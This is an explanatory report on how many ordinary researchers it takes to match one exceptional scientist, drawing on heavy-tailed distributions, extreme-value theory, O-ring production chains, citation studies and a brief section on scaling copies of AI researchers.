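# Whether many ordinary researchers can match one exceptional scientist

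## What the question asks and what would count as a match

A small number of scientists produce a large share of published research, and a larger share of the research that later work builds on. Historians, sociologists and economists of science disagree about what follows from this. According to the Ortega hypothesis, progress rests on modest contributions from a great many average researchers, while according to the Newton hypothesis, it comes mostly from a few leading figures. The underlying question is whether enough ordinary researchers could do what one exceptional scientist does and, if so, how many it would take.

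This report compares working professionals in the same field. An ordinary researcher is someone near the field's median, with the usual training and a research job. An exceptional scientist is someone whose output, or whose best results, are far into the upper tail. The exchange rate is the number of ordinary researchers who together equal one exceptional scientist. It may be three or three million, and for some kinds of work no number may be enough.

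No fixed number of ordinary researchers equals one exceptional scientist, partly because "equal" can refer to different achievements. A group might match her total output over some period, counted in papers, measurements or whatever the field uses. It might match her best single result, such as a theorem or a drug. Or it might reach a given result as soon as she would have. A group can easily meet one of these standards without meeting the others. Fifty chemists of middling ability will probably publish more than any individual chemist within a year, but they may never write a paper as good as an exceptional chemist's best. A group that does reach her result may do so a decade late, which matters far more for a vaccine than for a theorem in number theory.

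### How far the top stands above the middle

The number of ordinary researchers needed to match an exceptional scientist's total output depends on how unequal researchers are, and so on the shape of a distribution. Daniel and Todd's *How much does performance differ between people?*, a review of research on job performance, illustrates two such shapes with strangers walking into a room one at a time. Each new tallest person is a centimetre or two taller than the previous one, but each new richest person tends to beat the previous one by a wider margin than the last, and the first billionaire may own more than everybody else in the room combined. Height has a thin-tailed distribution, while wealth has a heavy-tailed one, in which very large values are common enough that a few cases hold much of the total.

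Heavy tails can arise when many factors multiply. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley speculated that publishing a paper takes several separate abilities, such as finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop, and writing adequately. Daniel and Todd's account of his list has eight. If the abilities multiply, someone 50% better than the median at all eight produces about 26 times as much (1.5⁸), rather than the 50% more she would produce if they added. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, and the sum of many independent factors tends to follow a bell curve. The product of many independent factors therefore tends to follow a log-normal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve.

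Suppose the natural logarithm of researchers' output follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The researcher at the 99th percentile is 2.33 standard deviations above the middle, so she produces e^2.33, or about 10, times as much as the median researcher, and ten median researchers together match her output. About six researchers picked at random would also match it on average, because occasional high producers raise the mean to 1.65 times the median. In a log-normal distribution where the logarithm has standard deviation σ, the share of the total produced by everyone more than z standard deviations above the middle is the area of the standard bell curve beyond z − σ. Here that is the area beyond 1.33, so the top 1% produce about 9% of all output.

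Real occupations fall on both sides of this example. Daniel and Todd estimate that the top 1% of cooks and workers in jobs of similar complexity produce 3.7% of output. Among start-ups funded by the investor Y Combinator, the top 1% hold more than 80% of the value. In a model fitted to physicists with long careers, the top 1% of scientists receive about 7% of career citations. You can infer very little about inequality from the label "log-normal" alone, since with a standard deviation of 0.1 the 99th percentile is only 26% above the median and the curve looks like the one for height.

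The other common candidate is a Pareto tail, in which the chance of exceeding x falls as a fixed power of x. If the power is 2, doubling x always cuts the number of people above it to a quarter. In a log-normal distribution, each doubling cuts the number by a larger factor than the one before. The two are hard to tell apart over the range that anyone can observe. In a Pareto distribution with power 2, the top 1% hold 10% of the total, against 9% in the log-normal example, and the best researcher in a thousand produces about 22 times the median in both. But the best in a million produces about 116 times the median in the log-normal and about 700 times in the Pareto.

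The exchange rate between ordinary researchers and the very rarest scientists therefore depends on which curve is chosen, and the data are usually not enough to decide between curves. Daniel and Todd cite a statistical re-examination of 24 data sets that earlier papers had presented as power laws, the family that includes the Pareto. The power law fit clearly better than the alternatives in only one of the 24.

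### Differences seen afterwards and differences known beforehand

*How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, distinguishes performance measured after the fact from performance that someone could have predicted. Its example is a lottery, in which winnings are extremely unequal but every ticket is worth the same before the draw. If scientific success were a pure lottery, the exceptional scientist would differ from the others only in luck, and beforehand we would expect any one researcher to achieve as much as any other.

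Suppose instead that output is ability multiplied by luck, and that the two are independent. A researcher's expected output is then their ability times average luck, so expected differences between researchers depend only on ability. If ability and luck each account for half the variance of log output in the worked example, a researcher at the 99th percentile of ability can expect to produce about 5 times as much as one of median ability. The gap was 10 times when researchers were ranked by results, because those results also reflected luck.

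Scientists tend to cite what others already cite, so citation counts could have a heavy tail even if scientific ability did not, as 80,000 Hours points out. Still, there is decent evidence that some of the gap between scientists is predictable. Daniel and Todd report that each extra point a teenager scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad goes with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations later on. They think science is the only relevant field with direct evidence of heavy-tailed differences in predicted performance, though their review left them a little less confident that such differences are widespread.

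### How researchers' work combines

Even a known gap in ability does not fix the exchange rate, because it matters how one person's work joins up with another's.

Sometimes contributions add up, and the number of ordinary workers needed to match an exceptional one is her output divided by the output of one ordinary worker. Ten field biologists counting nesting birds on ten stretches of coast record about ten times as many nests as one would. If an unusually quick observer covers three stretches a day, three ordinary observers who cover one each can replace her. In *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, the economist Garett Jones calls work of this sort foolproof, where two mediocre workers supply as much effective labour as one excellent worker.

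In other work only the best attempt counts. A laboratory looking for a compound that blocks a particular enzyme needs only one that works. Thousands of failures use up money and time, but they don't make the successful compound less useful. The newsletter Experimental History argues that science as a whole is a "strong-link problem", in which quality depends on the best work and bad work hardly matters in the long run. The theories of phlogiston and the luminiferous ether were wrong, for example, but science advanced anyway. One reader replied that this is right for large leaps in understanding but wrong for the many small empirical questions that doctors and officials need answered, where the ordinary quality of studies matters a good deal. That seems correct, so the same field can contain both kinds of work. Where only the best attempt counts, the exchange rate depends on how quickly the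 best of many ordinary attempts improves as their number grows. It also depends on having a checker, which is a way to tell which attempt is good. A laboratory test can check whether a compound blocks the enzyme, but it is much less clear what could check a new theory of consciousness.

Other results need a long chain of steps, each depending on the last. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production of this kind and is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The chance of completing the whole chain is the product of the success rates of its steps. Suppose a chemist makes a complicated molecule in twenty steps, each starting from the product of the step before. An exceptional chemist who gets each step right 95% of the time completes the synthesis with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. An ordinary one who gets each step right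 80% of the time completes it with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, so a moderate gap at each step becomes a thirtyfold gap over the whole synthesis.

Kremer assumes that quantity cannot substitute for quality within one such chain, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. But his firms can run the whole chain as many times as they like, which gives a sort of exchange rate between quantity and quality. If 38 ordinary chemists each attempt the entire synthesis separately, the chance that at least one succeeds equals the exceptional chemist's 36%. With forty steps instead of twenty, matching the exceptional chemist takes about a thousand ordinary ones.

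The result changes if two ordinary chemists attempt each step, test both products and carry a good one forward. Both chemists fail only 4% of the time, so each step succeeds 96% of the time, and the pairs beat the exceptional chemist over a synthesis of any length. Much therefore depends on whether anyone can tell partway through that a step has gone wrong, and whether they can repeat it. Kremer considers production in stages where workers catch mistakes along the way, but in his model a mistake destroys the piece. The most skilled workers therefore end up on the last stages, much as Rembrandt left the canvas and most of the figure to assistants and painted the face and hands himself.

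These calculations also assume that people fail independently. If both chemists learned the same faulty technique from the same textbook, the second adds nothing. And if ordinary chemists have no chance of completing a step, adding more of them will not help.

### Buying time with staff

Economists who study growth usually handle the remaining kind of match, time to a given result, with one formula:

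pace of progress ∝ (number of researchers)^λ

The exponent λ is the parallelization exponent. A hundred times the staff gives a hundred times the pace at λ = 1, but only ten times the pace at λ = 0.5. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75, following earlier work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, and at that value the same increase in staff gives about 32 times the pace. Going ten times faster takes 10 times the staff at λ = 1, about 22 times at λ = 0.75 and 100 times at λ = 0.5.

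The main reason for a λ below 1 is duplication. A second factory produces a second batch of goods, but a second team that writes the same paper adds almost nothing, as the economist Phil Trammell observes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the exponent applies to researchers and their computing power taken together, so a laboratory that hires more people without buying more machines gains less than λ alone would suggest.

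The formula becomes hard to believe at large numbers. At λ = 0.5, it implies that a millionfold increase in staff would do a year's research in about nine hours, even if that research included experiments that take a week to run. Trammell objects that however many of today's engineers join the team at a robot factory, its productivity will not double in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. He proposes that the tools available at any given moment limit how many researchers a project can usefully absorb. A value of λ estimated from fields that doubled or tripled their staff would not reflect that limit.

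*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) raises a different objection. The standard model adds up research effort without distinguishing between types of researcher, which implies that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli calls this implausible. With any λ above zero, the formula always gives a number of ordinary researchers who could match an exceptional one, even for work where no number would be enough.

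### Why AI makes the question pressing

Once an AI model does research as well as an ordinary researcher, its developer can run as many copies as its computers will hold. The question is then whether those copies can together achieve more than the best human researcher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats large numbers of coordinated human-level agents, possibly all copies of one, as a plausible route to a collective intelligence well beyond any individual. But copies share their biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. There may also be tasks that no copy can do. Tadepalli models research as many interdependent tasks. If AI can perform half of them and people must still do the rest, his formula and his estimate of how poorly one task substitutes for another imply that even unlimited copies would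 raise research capacity only about sixfold.

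## How the best of many tries grows with their number

When only the best attempt counts, a group of ordinary researchers benefits from making many attempts. Each attempt at an idea or solution can be treated as a draw, meaning a random pick from a distribution of quality, and the best of n is the highest-quality result among n draws. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random numbers, describes how the best of n improves as n grows. We can use it to work out how many ordinary researchers it would take to match one exceptional scientist.

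### The chance that the next try is the best so far

Suppose a group makes K independent draws from one distribution and then makes one more. If there are no ties, each of the K + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best, so the newest is the best with probability 1/(K + 1). The economist Samuel Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, applies this rule to patents, which in his model go only to ideas that beat all earlier ones. The expected number of draws that beat all earlier ones is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which is about 7.5 for the first thousand draws and only 14.4 for the first million. A group that has made K draws needs another K draws to have an even chance of improving on its best result.

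The rule averages over lucky and unlucky histories. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), the economist Charles Jones proves a version that starts from the best result reached so far. Let F̄(x) be the probability that a single draw exceeds x, and let Z be the best of K draws. Z is below x only if all K draws are below x, which has probability (1 − F̄(x))^K. If x is chosen so that F̄(x) = m/K, the probability that K·F̄(Z) is at least m is (1 − m/K)^K, which approaches e^−m as K grows. So for large K, K·F̄(Z) approximately follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the chance that the next draw beats the current best is 1/K times a random factor that averages 1. After a thousand draws, that chance lies between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 330 about nine times out of ten.

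The proof assumes almost nothing about the distribution except that it is continuous, so chemists screening compounds and engineers testing wing shapes have the same chance of a new record after the same number of independent tries.

### How far the best rises

The size of the improvement does depend on the distribution. The best of K draws lies near the level that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/K, so its growth comes from setting F̄(x) = 1/K and solving for x:

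- With a Pareto tail, F̄(x) = x^−α and the best grows as K^(1/α).
- With an exponential tail, F̄(x) = e^−x and the best grows as ln K.
- With a normal tail, F̄(x) falls roughly as e^(−x²/2) and the best grows as about √(2 ln K).

The table's normal column gives the expected best draw in standard deviations above the average. The other two columns give it as a multiple of the average.

| Draws | Normal | Exponential | Pareto, α = 2 |
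|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 89 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 14.4 | 886 |

With a normal tail, the best of the first hundred draws averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the next 999,900 draws raise that by only another 2.4. The square-root formula is slightly too high, giving 5.3 at a million instead of 4.9. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a closer formula, (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, for samples of up to 100 million.

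### Two models of progress as a search

Kortum built a theory of economic growth on this arithmetic. In his model, researchers have ideas at a steady rate, and the quality of each idea comes from a fixed distribution. Producers use only the best idea so far for each product. A research staff of constant size wins fewer patents every year, because each new idea is less likely to beat the best so far. If the staff grows by a constant percentage each year, the extra ideas offset the falling odds, and the number of patents per year levels off.

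In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), Kortum tries to explain why American research employment had grown sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. A constant flow of patents produces steady growth only if each new best beats the old one by the same percentage on average, however good the old one was. This requires the quality of tries to follow a Pareto distribution.

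Jones is uneasy about assuming a Pareto tail and derives steady growth another way. He treats ideas as recipes that can each include or leave out any of N ingredients, which makes 2^N possible recipes. If the number of ingredients that researchers have evaluated grows exponentially, the number of recipes grows so fast that even thin tails produce steady growth. With an exponential tail, the quality of the best recipe grows in proportion to ln(2^N), and therefore to N. With a normal tail, it grows in proportion to √N, which halves the growth rate. With a log-normal tail, the growth rate rises without limit.

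Patent counts give some evidence on which model is closer. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, as Kortum's model implies. Jones's model implies an exponentially rising number, and by 2019 the US Patent Office was granting 390,000 a year, 186,000 of them to domestic inventors. Changes in patent law may explain part of the rise. But Jones also cites a count of "breakthrough" patents, identified by comparing each patent's text with earlier and later ones, that grew more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. That count was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980, however, so the evidence favours thin tails but is not conclusive.

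Nobody can test all 2^N recipes from N ingredients one at a time. Jones argues that researchers can dismiss most bad combinations immediately, much as chess grandmasters ignore most of the available lines of play. If that is right, a scientist who is unusually quick at dismissing them makes many more draws a year than she records in her notebooks. Knowing more ingredients would matter even more, since thirty ingredients make 1,024 times as many recipes as twenty. Several people who each know a different twenty can evaluate the recipes that mix their ingredients only if they work together.

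### Exchange rates from the tail

Suppose the quality of ideas follows a normal curve with the same spread for everybody, and the exceptional scientist's ideas average 3 standard deviations higher than ordinary ones. An ordinary idea then has about a 1 in 740 chance (probability 0.00135) of beating her average idea. About 740 ordinary ideas therefore match one of hers by the measure in *The Three Extreme Value Distributions* (Hansen, 2020), which is the level that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/N, for a sample of any size N. But 740 ordinary ideas have only a 63% chance of including one better than her average, and about 510 give an even chance.

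If the exceptional scientist has 100 ideas, the best of them is, by the same measure, 2.33 standard deviations above her own average. Her average is 3 standard deviations above the ordinary one, so her best idea is 5.33 above the ordinary average, a level that an ordinary idea reaches about once in 20 million. Matching it takes about 200,000 ordinary ideas for each of hers, compared with 740 when she has only one, although the gap in average quality is the same. The number rises because a normal tail thins faster the further out it goes. With a lead of 1 standard deviation, it takes about 6 ordinary ideas to match a single idea of hers, and about 23 for each of hers to match the best of 100.

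With an exponential tail, the number of ordinary draws needed to match one of the exceptional scientist's is the same at every level of quality. If her lead is three times the average ordinary draw, that number is e³, or about 20.

With a Pareto tail, it is more natural to express the exceptional scientist's advantage as a multiple. Suppose each of her ideas is worth ten times the ordinary idea of the same rank. An ordinary idea's value exceeds x with probability x^−α, and one of hers with probability (x/10)^−α, which is 10^α times as large. The exchange rate is therefore 10^α ordinary ideas for each of hers at any threshold, or 100 when α = 2. Matching the best of 100 of her ideas then takes 10,000 ordinary ones.

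The more heavy-tailed the value of each researcher's ideas, the fewer ordinary researchers it takes to match an exceptional scientist. If ordinary researchers' own ideas vary enormously in value, one of them will occasionally have a superb idea. A heavy tail in productivity across researchers has the opposite effect, because it makes a few scientists much more productive than the rest.

Estimates of α from real markets differ widely. *Economies of Extremes* (de Treville, Petty and Wager, 2014), a study of how many proposals a venture-capital firm should evaluate, estimates a tail equivalent to α = 2.5 from the returns on initial public offerings. At that value, matching a tenfold advantage takes about 316 draws. Kortum cites econometric estimates of the effect of research on productivity that imply an α above 10 in his model, which would raise the number to more than ten billion draws. The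 two estimates measure different things, and neither comes from the ideas of individual scientists.

Choosing between a Pareto and a log-normal tail matters almost as much. If the exceptional scientist has the same tenfold advantage but ideas are log-normal with a standard deviation of 1 in the logarithm, matching her median idea takes about 94 ordinary draws, close to the 100 needed under the Pareto with α = 2. Matching the best of 100 of her ideas, however, takes about 5,400 ordinary draws for each of hers under the log-normal, but still 100 under the Pareto. De Treville and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier research on innovation that a log-normal often fits heavy-tailed data better merely because few observations lie in the tail, which leads people to underestimate how heavy the tail is.

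The exceptional scientist's ideas might also vary more in quality. *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) lists four things that determine how good a group's chosen idea will be: how many ideas it has, their average quality, how much they vary, and how well the group can judge them. If quality is normally distributed, and a scientist's ideas are no better on average than her colleagues' but vary 1.5 times as much, matching the best of 100 of her ideas takes about 4,100 ordinary ones, or 41 for each of hers.

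### When no number is enough

All these calculations assume that ordinary ideas have some chance of reaching any level. Hansen's review includes a class of distributions that have a maximum, so this assumption is false for them. If ordinary ideas are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected best of K draws is K/(K + 1). This is 0.91 for ten draws and 0.999 for a thousand, but no number of draws can produce an idea worth 1.1. If a scientist's ideas sometimes exceed the ordinary maximum, no number of ordinary researchers can match those ideas.

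The group's tries could have a maximum below her level if understanding the problem takes mathematics that no ordinary researcher in the field can follow. This would be hard to notice from the group's own record. Jones points out that his theorem also covers distributions with a maximum, so after K tries the chance that the next one is a new best is still about 1/K. The group would keep setting records at the usual rate without ever reaching her level. Improvements that shrink towards zero would be a sign of a maximum, but they wouldn't prove it, because a thin-tailed distribution without a maximum also produces shrinking improvements.

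### How many tries are worth paying for

An organisation with a fixed budget also has to ask whether matching the exceptional scientist is worth the money. Dahan and Mendelson (2001), in *An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing*, treat product development as a search of this kind. A firm builds and tests several designs in parallel, pays a cost c for each test, and keeps the most profitable design.

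For a thin tail with scale parameter b, which measures the spread of profits, the expected profit from the best of n designs grows as b ln n. The nth design therefore adds about b/n, and the firm should stop when this falls to the cost of a test, c, which happens after b/c tests. If b is $100,000 and each test costs $1,000, the firm should test 100 designs and spend $100,000. If tests become half as expensive, it should run twice as many and spend the same total. If an exceptional designer's concepts are better by five times b, matching one of them would take about 150 ordinary designs (e⁵). At $1,000 a test, the last fifty would cost more than they added.

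For a heavy tail, the best number of tests is

n = [(b/(cα)) · Γ(1 − 1/α)]^(α/(α−1))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. With the same b and c and α = 2, the firm should test about 7,900 designs and spend $7.9 million. Halving the cost of a test now raises the number to about 31,400 and doubles total spending. Cheap testing therefore favours large numbers of ordinary attempts most strongly where results are very unequal.

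The venture-capital firm that de Treville and colleagues studied seems to have evaluated too few proposals. Over 11 years it received 3,631, evaluated about 700, invested in 35, and turned away 66 promising ones because its staff were too busy. In the study's model, the value of the best investments is proportional to the number of evaluations raised to the power 1/α. Evaluating those 66 as well would have increased the number of evaluations by 9% and the value of the investments by about 3.5%. On an average portfolio of $151 million, that is roughly $5 million, more than the extra staff would have cost.

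Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, analyse contests in which a firm pays only for the best entry. Each additional entrant lowers everyone's chance of winning and so makes everyone work less hard, so some earlier economists had recommended admitting as few as two. Terwiesch and Xu show that the wider range of solutions from more entrants can outweigh the lost effort. Programming contests have since made it possible to test this prediction.

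### Researchers who think alike

Correlated draws are attempts that tend to succeed or fail together, like those of two chemists who learned the same faulty technique. A simple model divides the quality of each attempt into a part shared by all attempts and a part unique to that attempt. If the correlation between attempts is ρ, the shared part accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance. Taking the best of many attempts selects only on the unique part, so the expected gain is √(1 − ρ) times the gain from independent attempts.

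At a correlation of 0.5, the best of a thousand draws is on average 0.71 × 3.24, or 2.29, standard deviations above the mean, which about 55 independent draws would match. At a correlation of 0.9, the best of a thousand draws does about as well as the best of four independent ones, and the best of a million does about as well as the best of ten. This correlation matters for AI systems, where thousands of samples may come from the same model.

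A group of like-minded researchers is also riskier than these averages suggest. Many of them will succeed if their shared approach is right, but if it is wrong, hiring more people with the same training will help very little.

### Picking out the best attempt

The calculations so far assume a perfect checker, whether it is a proof checker, an experiment or a panel of judges. If the checker's scores instead have a correlation of r with true quality, the expected true quality of the highest-scoring attempt is only r times as far above average as that of the real best. At r = 0.5, picking the highest-scoring of a thousand attempts gives an expected gain of 1.62 standard deviations, which a perfect checker would achieve with about 12 attempts.

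| Conditions (normal tails) | 1,000 draws are worth | 1,000,000 draws are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0.5, perfect checker | 55 | 2,000 |
| Correlation 0.9, perfect checker | 4 | 10 |
| Independent draws, checker at 0.5 | 12 | 80 |
| Correlation 0.5, checker at 0.5 | 3 | 6 |

The last row assumes that the checker's errors are independent from one attempt to the next. If a mediocre checker chooses among the ideas of a thousand researchers who think somewhat alike, they do about as well as three independent researchers with a perfect checker.

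People may be poor at picking out the best of many ideas, as an experiment by Girotra and colleagues suggests. It compared teams that worked together throughout with groups whose members first worked alone and then met. The researchers measured the quality of each idea with about 20 ratings from an online panel and with a survey of around 40 consumers. The groups whose members started alone produced about three times as many ideas in the same time, and their ideas were better on average. These groups were also better at picking out their best ideas, but both kinds of group judged quality poorly in absolute terms.

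An exceptional scientist may owe much of her advantage to judgement. Suppose her ideas are no better than anyone else's, but her assessments of them have a correlation of 0.9 with their true quality, compared with 0.5 for the panel judging everyone else's. If she pursues the idea she likes best out of ten, the panel needs more than 200 ideas from ordinary researchers to choose one as good. This advantage disappears if everyone has the same reliable laboratory test.

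### Chains of steps

Chains of dependent steps, like the chemical synthesis described earlier, magnify differences in skill. Suppose a project has ten steps, and an ordinary researcher gets each right half the time while an exceptional one does so 90% of the time. If nobody can detect a mistake until the end, the ordinary researcher completes the project once in 1,024 attempts and the exceptional one about once in three, which is about 360 times as often.

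If both researchers can check each step, repeat it if it fails, and keep it once it works, the ordinary one needs 20 step-attempts on average and the exceptional one about 11, so her advantage is less than twofold. Even one reliable check halfway through cuts the 360-fold advantage to about 19-fold, because a mistake then spoils five steps rather than ten. For this kind of work, a better way to test intermediate results may help more than hundreds of additional researchers.

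### The least secure assumptions

The weakest point is probably the shape of the tail far beyond the data. The figure of 20 million depends on a normal curve being accurate more than five standard deviations out, where nobody has measured the quality of ideas. If 1% of ordinary ideas came from a curve twice as wide as the rest, the overall standard deviation would rise by only about 1.5%, which few studies would detect. But the number of ordinary ideas needed to match the best of 100 from the exceptional scientist would fall from 20 million to about 26,000. The number needed to match her average idea would change much less, from 740 to about 500. Estimates for typical good work are therefore far more reliable than those for once-in-a-generation results.

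The assumption that draws are independent is nearly as doubtful, since researchers in a field read the same papers. Jones leaves correlated draws to future work. He notes that his result probably holds if the correlation between recipes falls quickly as they become less alike, but there is no guarantee that it does.

The models also treat research as blind sampling. Terwiesch and Xu reserve this description for what they call trial-and-error projects, where nobody can predict an experiment's result or learn anything from it about the next one. They contrast these with routine engineering tasks, whose outcome depends only on expertise and effort. In such tasks, a second try by the same person with the same effort adds nothing, and a larger group helps only if it includes somebody more expert.

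In most research, people learn from earlier attempts. A group that shares its failures can avoid repeating them, which makes later attempts better than earlier ones. Successes can also change what everyone else is able to find. Kortum leaves such spillovers out to keep his model simple, and suggests adding them by letting discoveries shift the distribution of techniques still to be found. An exceptional scientist's best idea might then improve every later attempt by ordinary researchers, so counting how many attempts it takes to match that idea would understate her contribution.

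## What publication and citation records show about top scientists

Most of the evidence on how unequal scientists are comes from counts of their papers and citations. In *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity*, Alfred Lotka (1926) counted the papers by each author listed under A and B in an index of chemistry papers from 1907 to 1916. Of 6,891 authors, 3,991 had one paper, 1,059 had two and 493 had three. The number with n papers was about 1/n² of the number with one, a pattern later called Lotka's law. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... sums to π²/6, or about 1.64, so the law implies that about 61% of authors (1/1.64) publish exactly one paper, compared with 58% in Lotka's data.

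Lotka repeated the count using a short history of physics up to 1900 that listed only outstanding contributions. It named 1,325 people, 59% of them only once, and the number of people fell with additional mentions at almost the same rate as it had for the chemists. Important work therefore seems to be about as unequally distributed as papers in general, at least among people who did any.

In Lotka's table, the chemists with one paper each wrote about 17% of all the papers. The 71 most prolific, about 1% of all the chemists, wrote nearly as many, an average of 54 each. The median chemist wrote one paper, so it took roughly 54 median chemists to match the output of an average chemist in the top 1%. Many of those with one paper were probably students or people who soon left research, so the gap between working researchers was probably smaller. Lotka also credited joint papers to the senior author,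 and he warned that the highest total, 346 papers in ten years under the name Abderhalden, was not the work of one person unassisted.

Lotka's inverse-square law overestimates the number of extremely prolific scientists. It implies that about 42 of the 6,891 chemists would have more than 100 papers, but only four did. Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, refitted the chemistry data with an extra factor of about e^(−0.017n), which makes very high totals rarer, and the fit improved clearly. He cautions that in a sample this large, small differences between curves can produce impressive test statistics. Still, anyone who applies the inverse-square law to the most prolific scientists will probably overestimate how many ordinary ones it takes to match their output.

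### Shockley's eight abilities

Lotka thought the shape of such a curve revealed little or nothing about its cause. Shockley (1957) proposed a cause in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, having found that some laboratory researchers published at least fifty times as fast as others. According to Zener (1968), more than a third of the staff in a typical laboratory of the kind Shockley studied published nothing in four years.

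Shockley's explanation was that the eight abilities described earlier multiply together. Each is a hurdle that a paper has to clear, and the later ones include learning from criticism, submitting the paper and persisting with revisions. If p₁ to p₈ are a researcher's chances of clearing each hurdle, her rate of publication is proportional to p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈. Being 50% better at all eight gives the 26-fold advantage calculated earlier, but being 50% better at only one raises output by 50%. A researcher who is hopeless at one hurdle publishes almost nothing, however good she is at the other seven.

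According to the blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, Shockley also argued that a laboratory that wanted the most papers for its money should pay whatever it took to hire the best researchers. They cost perhaps 50% to 100% more than average ones but produced around ten times as much.

That advice assumes that everybody works alone. One reader of the post pointed out that collaborators can cover for each other's weak steps. Suppose, in Shockley's model, that the logarithm of output has a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier example, and that the eight abilities are independent and equally important. If three researchers each have median overall output but different strengths, and each step goes to whichever of them is best at it, together they produce about nine times as much as the median researcher, almost matching the tenfold lead of someone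 at the 99th percentile.

The calculation favors the team because it assumes that members know who is best at what and lose nothing when they hand work over. It also assumes that ability at one step is unrelated to ability at another, which is doubtful. If the person who thinks of the best problems also tends to write the best papers, dividing the work helps much less.

### How much of a paper's success is luck

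Counting papers gives a routine note the same weight as a breakthrough, so later studies have mostly used citations. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) followed 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be her first, her last or any in between. They found the same pattern in six other disciplines. This gives some support to treating papers as random draws, since a scientist's later papers were apparently no better than her earlier ones.

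They then compared two models. In the pure-luck model, every paper's citations come from the same distribution, and scientists differ only in how many papers they write. This model failed. Physicists who wrote more papers had better best papers than it implied, and those with an outstanding paper usually had a strong record in their other papers too. The second model adds a personal factor:

citations = Q × p

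Here p is the luck of the project, drawn from the same distribution for everyone, and Q is a number specific to each scientist that stays the same throughout her career. The model fitted the records closely when it included Q.

For individual papers, luck matters much more than Q. In the fitted model, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 0.96 for p and 0.46 for Q, so luck accounts for about 82% of the variance in the logarithm of citations. A physicist at the 99th percentile of Q gets 2.9 times as many citations as a median physicist for an equally lucky paper. By the extreme-value calculation in the previous section, median physicists need to write about seven papers to produce one that matches a typical paper of hers. If she writes 100 papers, they need about 3,300 to match her best one, which is the output of 33 median physicists who each write 100.

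Scientists with very low Q need far more papers to match those with very high Q. Sinatra and colleagues compare a scientist with Q = 10, whose best paper out of 100 can expect about 250 citations, with one at Q = 1.2, whose best can expect about 30. Doubling the weaker scientist's output would add only about seven citations to her best paper. They conclude that scientists with low Q are very unlikely to get lucky, however much they publish. That is right for one person, who can't write a hundred times as many papers, but a large group can. On the fitted curve, it would take about 330,000 papers at Q = 1.2, or 3,300 careers of 100 papers, to match the best of 100 papers at Q = 10. This figure depends on the far tail of the log-normal, where the data are thin.

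Q seems to be a lasting difference between scientists. For 95% of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, Q changed no more between the first and second halves of their careers than would be expected by chance. Ranking physicists by Q also identified Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations or number of papers. *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails* (Sajindra and Ó Colgáin, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Ireland, where researchers with more than one paper in the most-cited tenth of their field in a given year kept producing such papers in later years.

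But a stable Q does not necessarily reflect talent. Sinatra and colleagues don't know where it comes from, and they mention education, institution, gender and the size of the research community as possible influences. Their sample also excludes people who left research early, so the median physicist in it belongs to a select group who stayed for at least two decades.

### The Ortega and Newton hypotheses

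The Ortega hypothesis is named after the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who wrote that experimental science had progressed largely through the work of astonishingly mediocre men. The rival hypothesis is named after Isaac Newton because of his remark about standing on the shoulders of giants. A third possibility, the Ecclesiastes hypothesis, is that scientific advances are mostly due to chance.

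The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole made the best-known early test in 1972. They took the most-cited paper by each of 84 physicists and looked at whose work it cited. According to the blog Nintil, 60% of the citations went to researchers at nine leading departments, which employed 21% of physicists. Physicists in those departments therefore received between five and six times as many citations per head as other physicists. Papers of limited importance also mainly cited the work of a small elite. The Coles suggested that physics might advance as fast with far fewer physicists.

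One objection is that the elite still cited many lesser-known researchers. The Coles replied that these researchers had many "functional equivalents". They argued that the physicist Murray Gell-Mann would be hard to replace, but somebody he cited once would be much easier to replace. This may well be true, but their data can't establish it, because a citation shows that a physicist used someone's work, not how many others could have done it. And even if each of the lesser-known researchers is replaceable, somebody still has to do their work.

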